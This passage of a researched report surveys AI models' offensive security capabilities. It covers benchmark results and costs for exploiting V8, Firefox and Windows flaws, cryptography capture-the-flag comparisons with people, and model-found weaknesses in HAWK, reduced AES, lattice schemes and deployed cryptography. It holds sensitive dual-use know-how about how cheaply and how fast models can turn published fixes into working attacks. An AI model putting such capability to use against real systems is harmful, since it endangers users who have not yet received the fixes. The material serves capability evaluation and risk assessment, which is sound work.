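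A program grades each attempt on 16 capabilities, which range from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice inside V8. Only the last counts as full success. The program repeats its checks under randomised conditions, so a model can't pass by copying fixed values from a published exploit. Each model gets three attempts per flaw, and the main results combine what it achieved across all three.

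The table gives results from May 2026 for five of the nine models.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8 | Got past V8's internal barrier | Full success | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
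| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

None of the eight publicly available models fully succeeded on any flaw in the standard test. GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which is still limited to Anthropic's partners, succeeded on 18 flaws in the standard test and on 16 when the test program also reminded it to keep going or wrap up. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 different flaws across the two versions. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

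Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost about $25,000 at $204 per attempt, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it fully exploited. The public models' attempts cost less but produced almost no exploits. Many of those attempts also ended before the models had used all their turns, so Lee and Brumley infer that the models lacked the ability to finish and that a bigger budget would not have helped much.

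Newer models soon had that ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. No whole number of flaws out of 41 comes to 78.5%, so the score must average over attempts or give partial credit. Under either method, 100% should mean full success on every flaw.

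OpenAI was concerned that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

The drop from 100% to 39% may have happened because the newer flaws are harder to exploit, not because the model remembered the older ones. Lee and Brumley took their flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so people may already have shown that many of them were exploitable, while a flaw can be rated serious without anyone knowing how to exploit it. The improvement over the previous model is also larger on the new flaws than on the old ones, which is hard to explain by memory. Still, 39% is the better guide to what Astra could do with next month's fixes.

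OpenAI got these results with special access. The version it first released to the public refuses to build exploits.

Models score lower on *ExploitGym*, a broader benchmark of 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Researchers at four universities and institutes developed it with contributions from AI companies. In its main test, models have two hours and face fewer defences. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%) and Opus 4.6 exploited only 15. OpenAI later reported 42.4% for Astra. The short time limit may help explain why scores are lower despite the weaker defences, and many of the flaws may not be exploitable at all.

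### Forescout's repeated test

The security company Forescout tested whether an inexperienced attacker could get a working exploit from a model, using tasks much easier than exploiting a modern browser. In 2025 it tested 50 models, and 93% failed at exploit development. In 2026 it tested eight, and four completed the simpler of two exploit tasks taken from an online training game. Two of those four models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also completed the harder task.

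The 2025 success rate of 7% and the 2026 rate of 50% are not directly comparable. The 2025 group included many weak models, some sold on criminal forums, while Forescout chose the 2026 group from the previous year's best performers and models that did well on other benchmarks.

Forescout's table allows a fairer comparison because it includes Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models, DeepSeek and Qwen in both years. Three of these five families completed the simpler task in 2025 but only two did in 2026, and the number completing the harder task fell from two to one. This is partly because OpenAI's newer model refused both tasks, and partly because the models had to work alone in 2026, whereas in 2025 a researcher worked through each exploit by hand with the model's advice. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, got sidetracked by small errors that a person might have corrected. The test therefore supports the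 claim that models need less help more strongly than the claim that they can build harder exploits.

The price was low even for the models that failed. DeepSeek's newer model attempted all its tasks for under $0.70.

### From published fixes to exploits

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether several Claude models could turn software fixes into exploits soon after the fixes were published. Given 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two. Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, but Mythos Preview still turned eight of 21 fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model in the test produced one. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

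Most people couldn't use Mythos Preview at the time, so the research group Epoch AI asked whether an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of one such model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 about half a year behind the best closed models.

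The model received one version of Firefox at a time, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers told it to look for fixes that users didn't yet have and gave it no further help. It decided for itself which code changes were relevant to security. An attack counted as successful if merely opening a web page let the attacker obtain a file from the visitor's computer.

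GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The six-out-of-six result is limited evidence because the successes were not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, so the fixes alone were not enough. Mozilla repaired that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

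The $1,000 figure also leaves out most of the spending. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal wouldn't need to repeat all of it, but would probably waste some money too. Epoch AI spent around $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded.

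Still, the result suggests that models from outside the leading AI companies are also a threat during the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, which shortens the wait for a typical fix, but an exploit that takes two days to build can be ready before the update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

### How this compares with human specialists

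The human figures published alongside these tests come from past exploits, not from specialists working on the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. They also cite the Citrix Bleed flaw of 2023, where a public exploit appeared after about two weeks, and the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's fix.

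These are calendar dates, and nobody knows how many hours of work they represent. An attacker might have started late, or finished early and kept the exploit secret. WannaCry is an especially poor guide because its makers reused an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. The drop from weeks to hours is probably real, but these dates can't show how much faster a model is than a specialist who starts work as soon as a fix appears.

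The costs of using models and specialists are also hard to compare. Google's $10,000 bounty for a V8 exploit is about seven times what Mythos Preview cost per exploited flaw on ExploitBench but, like the contest prizes for Linux exploits, it doesn't show what the work costs. As a rough comparison, the $2,000 that each Windows exploit cost would pay for about 13 hours of a specialist's time at a hypothetical $150 an hour. The model is cheaper if a specialist would need more than 13 hours per exploit on average, including time spent on flaws that led nowhere. The history suggests that specialists usually would, though none of these tests measured it.

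Lee, who builds V8 exploits himself, reports that he and another specialist had discussed one possible approach and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out successfully. He and Brumley also report other cases where experienced researchers underestimated how far the model would get with a flaw.

Microsoft's ratings provide a weaker comparison. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them, but triggering a flaw is easier than building a full exploit. It also built a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely", which is more telling.

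### What a perfect score leaves out

On ExploitBench, a model is told exactly which version of V8 it is attacking and can test its work as often as its turn limit allows. A real attacker may not know the victim's version and may get only one attempt before someone notices. Lee and Brumley require an exploit to work in three randomised rounds, which rules out lucky successes, but they don't test it on other versions. They also don't test whether a model can evade security software or build a usable attack tool around the exploit.

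The model's own inconsistency matters less, because an attacker can discard failed attempts in private and use one that worked. On the median flaw that Mythos Preview fully exploited, two of its three attempts succeeded.

ExploitBench keeps V8's defences on, but V8 is only part of a browser. Cheng and colleagues compare full success on ExploitBench to taking over a single tab, with further barriers protecting the rest of the computer. GLM-5.3 failed to break through the defences of Chrome as a whole. The best closed models might succeed, since OpenAI reports that Astra, in expert-led tests, got through all the defences of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer itself.

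The benchmark also specifies the flaw, whereas an attacker has to decide which of many patched flaws is worth exploiting and then find valuable systems that still lack the fix. GLM-5.3 picked the flaw itself in the Firefox tests, but Epoch AI had chosen the program and set up the machines. When Irregular gave models current software and a goal but no flaw, Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges. It solved none in the hardest category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

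## How well do models solve cryptographic challenges set for people?

Most capture-the-flag contests include a cryptography category. Models from the first half of 2025 solved at best 56% of the challenges in the largest collection, while leading contestants solved about 81%. By April 2026, the best model solved every challenge in an older, widely used public set on every attempt. That set can no longer show improvement, and there is much less evidence on harder challenges.

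### What a challenge asks

The solver usually gets the source code of a program that encrypts or signs data, and either its output or a connection to a server that runs it. The organisers have deliberately weakened the scheme, for example by making the program choose its secret numbers from too small a range. The solver has to recover a secret, typically the original message.

Solving a cryptographic challenge means recognising the weakness, working out mathematically how it exposes the secret, and writing code to do the calculation. The mathematics can come from several fields, including number theory and the study of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *KryptoPilot* (2026), a paper on an agent for these challenges, gives this breadth as one reason why cryptography has consistently had the lowest solve rates in capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions.

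Attacking deployed cryptography is a different problem because an algorithm such as AES, the standard method for encrypting data, may have no practical weakness to find. Experts have studied AES since the 1990s. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the weaknesses planted in CTFs with the accidental ones in real algorithms, some of which experts missed despite years of scrutiny.

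A CTF score is more informative about implementation flaws, which can be serious. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5.2 Thinking* cites a 2020 flaw in how Windows checked digital signatures, which attackers could have used to impersonate websites.

### The comparison with people

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison between models and people. It tested 17 models, the newest from mid-2025, on multiple-choice questions, CTF challenges and mathematical proofs. Experts spent more than 540 hours preparing and checking the material. Each of the three parts has its own human baseline, and these are very different.

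The 135 multiple-choice questions came mostly from university exams and online practice sets, and the experts reworded all of them. Three doctoral students specialising in cryptography had up to 12 hours to answer them, using one textbook and a basic calculator. The models had neither the book nor a calculator.

For the CTF part, Wang and colleagues collected 150 challenges from established contests, 137 of them from 2023 or later. Each model worked as an agent that could write and run code, and it had three attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 actions per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. For the human comparison, they used contest scoreboards to find the success rates of the top ten participants in each contest, which they could do for 100 of the 150 challenges.

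The 30 proof problems came from cryptography courses at a leading university, which had never put them online. In a typical problem, the solver must prove that a scheme is secure or insecure. The human baseline is the top five scores from each exam or assignment. Two newer models graded the answers using a marking scheme written by experts. On a sample of 306 answers, their marks agreed closely with the experts' marks (a correlation of 0.90).

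The table shows the two models with the best CTF results. "o3-high" is OpenAI's o3 set to reason for longer.

| Part | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-high | People | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | about 93% | just under 96% | about 92% | Three doctoral students |
| CTF challenges | 56.0% | 54.0% | 81.2% | Top ten in each contest |
| Proofs | 85.4% | 82.9% | 94.0% | Top five scores in each exam or assignment |

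The approximate figures for Gemini and the students follow from the overall scores that Wang and colleagues report. On its ordinary setting, o3 got 132 of the 135 multiple-choice questions right, the highest score. The best student got 127.

The multiple-choice comparison is the fairest of the three because nobody chose the students based on their test scores. But it is also the least relevant to an attack, which requires much more than textbook knowledge.

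The CTF gap of 25 percentage points is harder to interpret. The human score of 81% comes from the top ten in each contest, and many entries are teams, so an ordinary cryptographer working alone would probably score well below that. The models' scores also cover all 150 challenges while the human score covers only 100, and the other 50 could be easier or harder. Some contestants may have had help from a model too, since 102 of the challenges date from 2024 or later. For the proofs, taking the top five human scores after the exam selects for luck on the day as well as skill in cryptography. The models got some of the same benefit, because Wang and colleagues kept each model's best result from three runs.

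Models did well when a challenge rested on a well-known weakness, such as a misuse of RSA, a widely used encryption method. They did much worse on lattice problems. Experts who read the failed attempts found that models applied familiar attacks without first checking that the conditions for them held. The proofs had a similar problem. In one challenge, 15 of the 17 models designed a correct encryption scheme, but none gave a complete proof that it was secure.

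### Had the models seen the answers?

Official solutions to 85 of the 150 challenges were online, so Wang and colleagues compared success rates on those 85 with the rates on the other 65.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40 of the 85 challenges with official solutions (47%) and 44 of the 65 without (68%). If its successes came mainly from remembered solutions, it should have done better on the first group. All 17 models solved a larger share of the second group. The paper gives the weakest model, DeepSeek V3, the same percentage for both groups, but the counts, 9 of 85 and 9 of 65, work out to 11% and 14%.

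More than half of Gemini's 84 successes were on challenges with no official solution that it could have memorized, which is good evidence that the model could solve challenges itself.

This isn't evidence that memory never helped, because the two groups of challenges may differ in difficulty. Perhaps the organisers of harder contests are more likely to publish solutions. The results would be the same if Gemini could have solved only 30 of the 85 challenges without having seen a solution, and memory added ten more. The agreement among 17 models doesn't help much, since they all faced the same two groups. Comparing how well people did on each group would help, and the scoreboards Wang and colleagues collected could supply some of the data.

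Contestants also publish their own solutions after a contest, so a challenge without an official solution may still have an unofficial one online.

### Which tests have models outgrown?

All of these models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably score far above 56%. The newer results come from different tests, most of which have more generous rules.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 16 of 18 cryptographic challenges. Anthropic reported the same score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, later that month. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, compared with three in AICrypto. This matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

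$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 10% chance per attempt would solve a challenge 27% of the time with three attempts and 96% with 30. So 16 out of 18 (89%) can't be compared with 56% to measure progress.

The 18 challenges also seem to be mostly public. Anthropic's category totals include challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40 taken from four contests, of which Anthropic ran 37. Wang and colleagues count 16 of Cybench's challenges as cryptographic. If Anthropic classifies them the same way, between 13 and 16 of its 18 cryptographic challenges came from Cybench, and only two to five came from elsewhere. Both models solved every Cybench challenge they were given within 30 attempts, so their two failures must have been among the others. The nearly perfect score therefore mostly reflects performance on public challenges and is very weak evidence of how well the models would solve unpublished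 ones.

Anthropic describes the cryptographic set as having 22 challenges but reports results for 18, and does not explain the difference. It classes nine of the 22 as hard, which by its very rough estimate means each would take one person more than four hours.

Across all Cybench categories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 60% of attempts, Opus 4.5 on 79% and Opus 4.6 on 93%, at which point Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt, according to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published for it in April.

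In the same month that Anthropic called Cybench saturated, Liu and colleagues reported that models consistently failed its harder challenges. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues tested models available by the end of January, before Opus 4.6 came out. The Claude model they tested was Sonnet 4.5, which failed 40% of the time by Anthropic's figures.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AICrypto's multiple-choice questions are also close to saturation, but the 2025 models still had room to improve on its CTF challenges and proofs. AI companies have meanwhile shifted their attention to other tests. When Anthropic summarised the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 later in 2026, it named tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, and no puzzle collections.

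### A challenge written for experts

Irregular keeps its own challenges private so that models can't have seen them, but it has published a detailed account of one. The solver has to forge digital signatures in a scheme that Irregular invented for the challenge. The scheme's code disguises the mathematics and includes misleading hints. The last stage of the challenge has a two-minute time limit.

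OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, solved the challenge in about 420 turns for less than $20. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, a related model for programming, also solved it. Among earlier models, o1 concluded that the challenge was unsolvable, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max usually found the mathematical weakness but couldn't build a reliable attack.

GPT-5.2 Thinking identified the weakness by turn 21. It spent the other 400 or so turns on software engineering, mainly getting a poorly documented research program to work. Irregular notes that a person would probably find identifying the weakness harder, and earlier models had more trouble with it too. This suggests that mathematical insight was no longer the main obstacle, at least on this challenge.

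This is only one challenge, and Irregular chose it as an example after the model had solved it. The $20 covers only the successful run. No person attempted the challenge under the same conditions, though Irregular's staff had considerable trouble with the same research program when they wrote the intended solution. Irregular suggests that someone with low to moderate security knowledge might now be able to carry out attacks of this kind with a model's help, which may well be right, but the test didn't include such a person.

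Open-weight models have some of this ability too. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 is strong at cryptographic reasoning, among other skills.

### Live contests

Contests have the advantage of using new challenges. According to Anthropic, Claude failed every challenge it tried in April 2025 at PlaidCTF, one of the contests AICrypto draws on. That result covers all categories, not just cryptography, but it gives some idea of the starting point.

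*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptography as the category that "fell earliest". At DiceCTF 2026, a prominent international contest, the teams that first solved several medium-difficulty challenges openly credited their AI agents. At recent qualifying events, teams using models solved intermediate challenges faster than Macaulay and colleagues think a person plausibly could.

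Cryptography was the first category that models solved, although it had the lowest human solve rates. Macaulay and colleagues point out that cryptographic challenges consist mostly of readable text and code, and that a solver can test ideas on its own machine. Many of the easy and medium challenges also rest on well-known attacks. People find cryptographic challenges hard because the mathematics takes years to learn, which is much less of a barrier for a model trained on the textbooks.

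This small study is based on published benchmarks, public discussions, three interviews and the experience of researchers who compete. It has no count of the cryptographic challenges models solved at each event. Its claim about easy and medium challenges is probably correct, because it fits the Cybench results.

Macaulay and colleagues' claim about the hardest challenges is much less convincing. They write that the ceiling "is untouched" and that advanced lattice problems, isogenies (special maps between the curves used in some encryption) and purpose-built mathematical disguises still reliably defeat models. They argue that models recombine patterns from their training data and can't produce new mathematics. But GPT-5.2 Thinking had beaten a purpose-built mathematical disguise seven months before the paper appeared. The month the paper came out, Fluri and colleagues reported that five 2026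 models had each broken between 65% and 86% of 49 mostly real schemes with known practical attacks and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Some lattice and isogeny challenges may well remain out of reach, but the argument that models can't do original mathematics is a poor reason to expect that to last.

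## Have models found weaknesses in cryptography itself?

Models have found mathematical weaknesses in several cryptographic algorithms, including some that protect the internet today. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the findings about algorithms in use, but they have not named the algorithms or published the methods. The earlier results, from July and November, are public, and none threatens a system in use.

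### Flaws in the code and flaws in the mathematics

Claude Mythos Preview had already found implementation flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, as AISLE's system had in OpenSSL. Maintainers can fix such flaws with an update and keep the algorithm. If the mathematics is weak, the algorithm itself has to be replaced everywhere, which takes years, partly because both ends of a connection have to support the new one.

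Mathematical weaknesses vary widely in size. Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the number of steps the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. An attack that takes $2^{100}$ steps is impractical, and a discovery that cuts this to $2^{95}$ makes it 32 times faster but still impractical. Researchers would publish that discovery and might well call it an attack. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that cryptographers have a famously low bar for considering a standard broken.

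### July: HAWK and a shortened AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two main results from Mythos Preview, one on HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES. HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone builds a large enough one.

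| | HAWK | AES with 7 of its 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the best earlier attack | From $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps for the smallest version | 200 to 800 times faster |
| Time to find the attack | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| Cost of using the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| How people confirmed it | By running it | Two researchers studied it for nearly a month |
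| Systems in use affected | None | None |

The improvement for the smallest version of HAWK is a factor of $2^{26}$, or about 67 million. HAWK's designers had provided a deliberately weak version as a target, and the attack on it finishes in a few hours, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Attacking the larger versions remains impractical. The designers could restore security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Green thinks HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard.

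That outcome is a success for the US standards agency NIST, which asked for new signature schemes in 2022 so that experts could attack them before anyone relied on them. HAWK had survived two rounds of review over two years.

The AES result is much less important. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten in the version Anthropic studied, and researchers attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full one has. Attacks on seven rounds already existed, and Green describes this one as a modest improvement on work from 2013. It still takes $2^{89}$ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take over a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Green adds that because nobody can run the attack, it isn't clear how much of the calculated speed-up is real.

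Anthropic's more impressive result may be a preliminary attack on LEA that it mentions only briefly. LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for devices with little computing power. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ steps. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It does not affect the full cipher. Anthropic also reports a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent, and gains of less than tenfold against three other algorithms.

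Models also made new findings on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of cryptographic schemes that Fluri and colleagues released the same month. The paper's abstract, quoted in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), lists an attack that recovers the key of a scheme called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI.

Anthropic published nearly all the details of its two main results, including both papers, code demonstrating the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's reasoning on AES. HAWK's designers had received the attack in June, and US government and industry partners also saw advance copies. Anthropic consulted academics on whether the findings were valid.

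### What the people did

The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. This person mostly managed the project, for example by advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas. For AES, another researcher built the system in which the model worked, then sent it a few short messages, mostly urging it to seek more ambitious results. The model's responses had at first been that there was nothing left to find.

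In these cases, then, the models did more than speed up a specialist's work. Specialist knowledge mattered more afterwards, to check whether the results were true. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the AES attack and write it up. Green, who has used models for his own research, finds them better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. An attack that can be run, like the one on HAWK, largely avoids this problem because anyone can test whether it recovers the key.

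The 60 hours are hard to compare with the two years of human review, because nobody has published how many hours experts spent attacking HAWK in that time, and they had other candidates to examine. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about four months of a specialist's time. A good specialist with no other duties might have found the attack in those four months. Green points out that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics, and that public-key cryptography, the branch that includes signatures, has never had enough people studying it.

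Human cryptographers have also found more serious weaknesses in candidate standards than the model found in HAWK. During an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a scheme called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic's conclusion that Claude performs cryptographic research "at the level of top experts" is fair for HAWK, where the model found something important that experts had missed, but it is harder to support from the AES result alone.

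### November: four papers on lattices

Post-quantum cryptographic algorithms are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Two of NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which sets up the secret keys for encrypted connections, and ML-DSA, which makes digital signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, the many-dimensional grids that models also struggled with in the 2025 puzzle tests. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web's traffic.

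On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices with results found by an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new way a quantum computer could attack the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that using the new method against the two standards would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. NIST also assessed the research and "remains confident" in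 its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). The security firm Trail of Bits agreed that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography (Ryan, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026).

### How a faster method can be useless

Computer scientists usually compare methods by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. The new lattice method is faster in this sense. The lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA are made of structured components, and two numbers describe their size: the degree $n$ of each component and the number of components, $k$. CIRG gives the new method's running time, leaving out less important factors, as

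$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ is some fixed polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays the same, the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of $n$. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial growth, and it is far slower than exponential growth, where each fixed increase in $n$ multiplies the work by the same amount. Cryptographers had not expected an attack on these lattices to scale so well.

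A method whose number of steps grows more slowly eventually needs fewer steps, but this may happen only at sizes far larger than any people use. As an invented example, suppose an old method takes $2^{n/2}$ steps and a new one takes $n^{20\log_2 n}$.

| Size $n$ | Steps for the old method | Steps for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1280}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2880}$ |
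| 8,192 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{3380}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{32768}$ | $2^{5120}$ |

The new method starts to outperform the old one somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192, but neither is usable at that point. At 256, the old method is already impractical and the new one is far worse.

Both real standards fix $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing $k$. The new method's running time has $k$ in the exponent, so it rises quickly as $k$ increases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce this dependence on $k$.

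CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the lowest security level of either standard would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations. $2^{1000}$ has 302 digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet. CIRG calls the scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that are efficient in theory but need too much computation ever to be used.

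The result still matters because people build on each other's attacks. CIRG expects someone to improve this one soon, but leaves open whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. The attack exploits the same structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. According to CIRG, separate recent work does give slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers, based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are).

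*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), a related paper by a single researcher, credits ChatGPT-5.6 Sol with finding the main result in a conversation in July and a later OpenAI model with improving it in September. The human author verified and simplified the algorithm, with further help from models, and takes responsibility for its correctness. The paper also explains that the algorithm isn't an attack on the standard lattice problem used in encryption, because it needs many more samples than the known link between the two problems can supply.

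### December: cryptography now in use

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that recent AI advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

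The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the government's effort. Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

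The NSA's warning came two days after the lattice papers, so it was easy to misread as a response to them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented it that way. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) was more cautious and noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and had not changed its guidance on lattice-based standards.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different principles. The companies said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

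The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have not named the algorithms or given costs. They also do not describe how much the researchers contributed, so it is unclear whether the models worked largely alone, as on AES, or supported expert cryptographers. It is also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weakness.

The US and British governments have both vouched for the findings, but no outside researcher has published a review. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He too saw no immediate threat. Government confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses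 exist, but outsiders can't judge from it how close those weaknesses are to a usable attack.

The reasons for secrecy are stronger with a cryptographic weakness than with a software flaw. A company that finds a bug in a browser can tell the browser's maker, wait for the update and then publish. No single organisation can update an algorithm that is built into millions of products, so a published attack could remain useful to attackers for years. In July, Anthropic said it would be prudent to consider what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate practical consequences. The December findings are apparently less urgent, but they required much the same decision.

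In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, written the day before the companies' statement, Soghoian (2026) described the public as working from "breadcrumbs" while the experts who knew the facts were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet in order to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. This limits any comparison with human cryptographers, because the models found something the public research community had missed but others may already have known.

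### A warning to migrate, or theory reported as a break?

Some people have concluded from these events that organisations should replace older cryptography now, before an attack becomes practical. Others have concluded that the press and social media users have once again mistaken a theoretical advance for broken encryption.

The second view fits the lattice papers well. Rumours had spread for two weeks before their release, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) replies that a mathematical breakthrough "is not necessarily a cryptographic break". Weakening an assumption about a problem's difficulty may leave the algorithms built on it usable. The lattice attack, for example, would take an impractical amount of computation. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings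 spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

Knodel and Geller wrote on 3 December, before the companies' statement. The December findings are harder to dismiss as misreported theory, because they concern algorithms in use and two governments take them seriously. An attack may still be a long way off. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, and the later statement is consistent with that view.

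The companies' plans are probably the best public evidence of how serious they think the problem is. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. A company would be unlikely to make such an expensive change only for publicity. The companies also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. Two American laboratories reached findings of this kind separately within months, so others may too.

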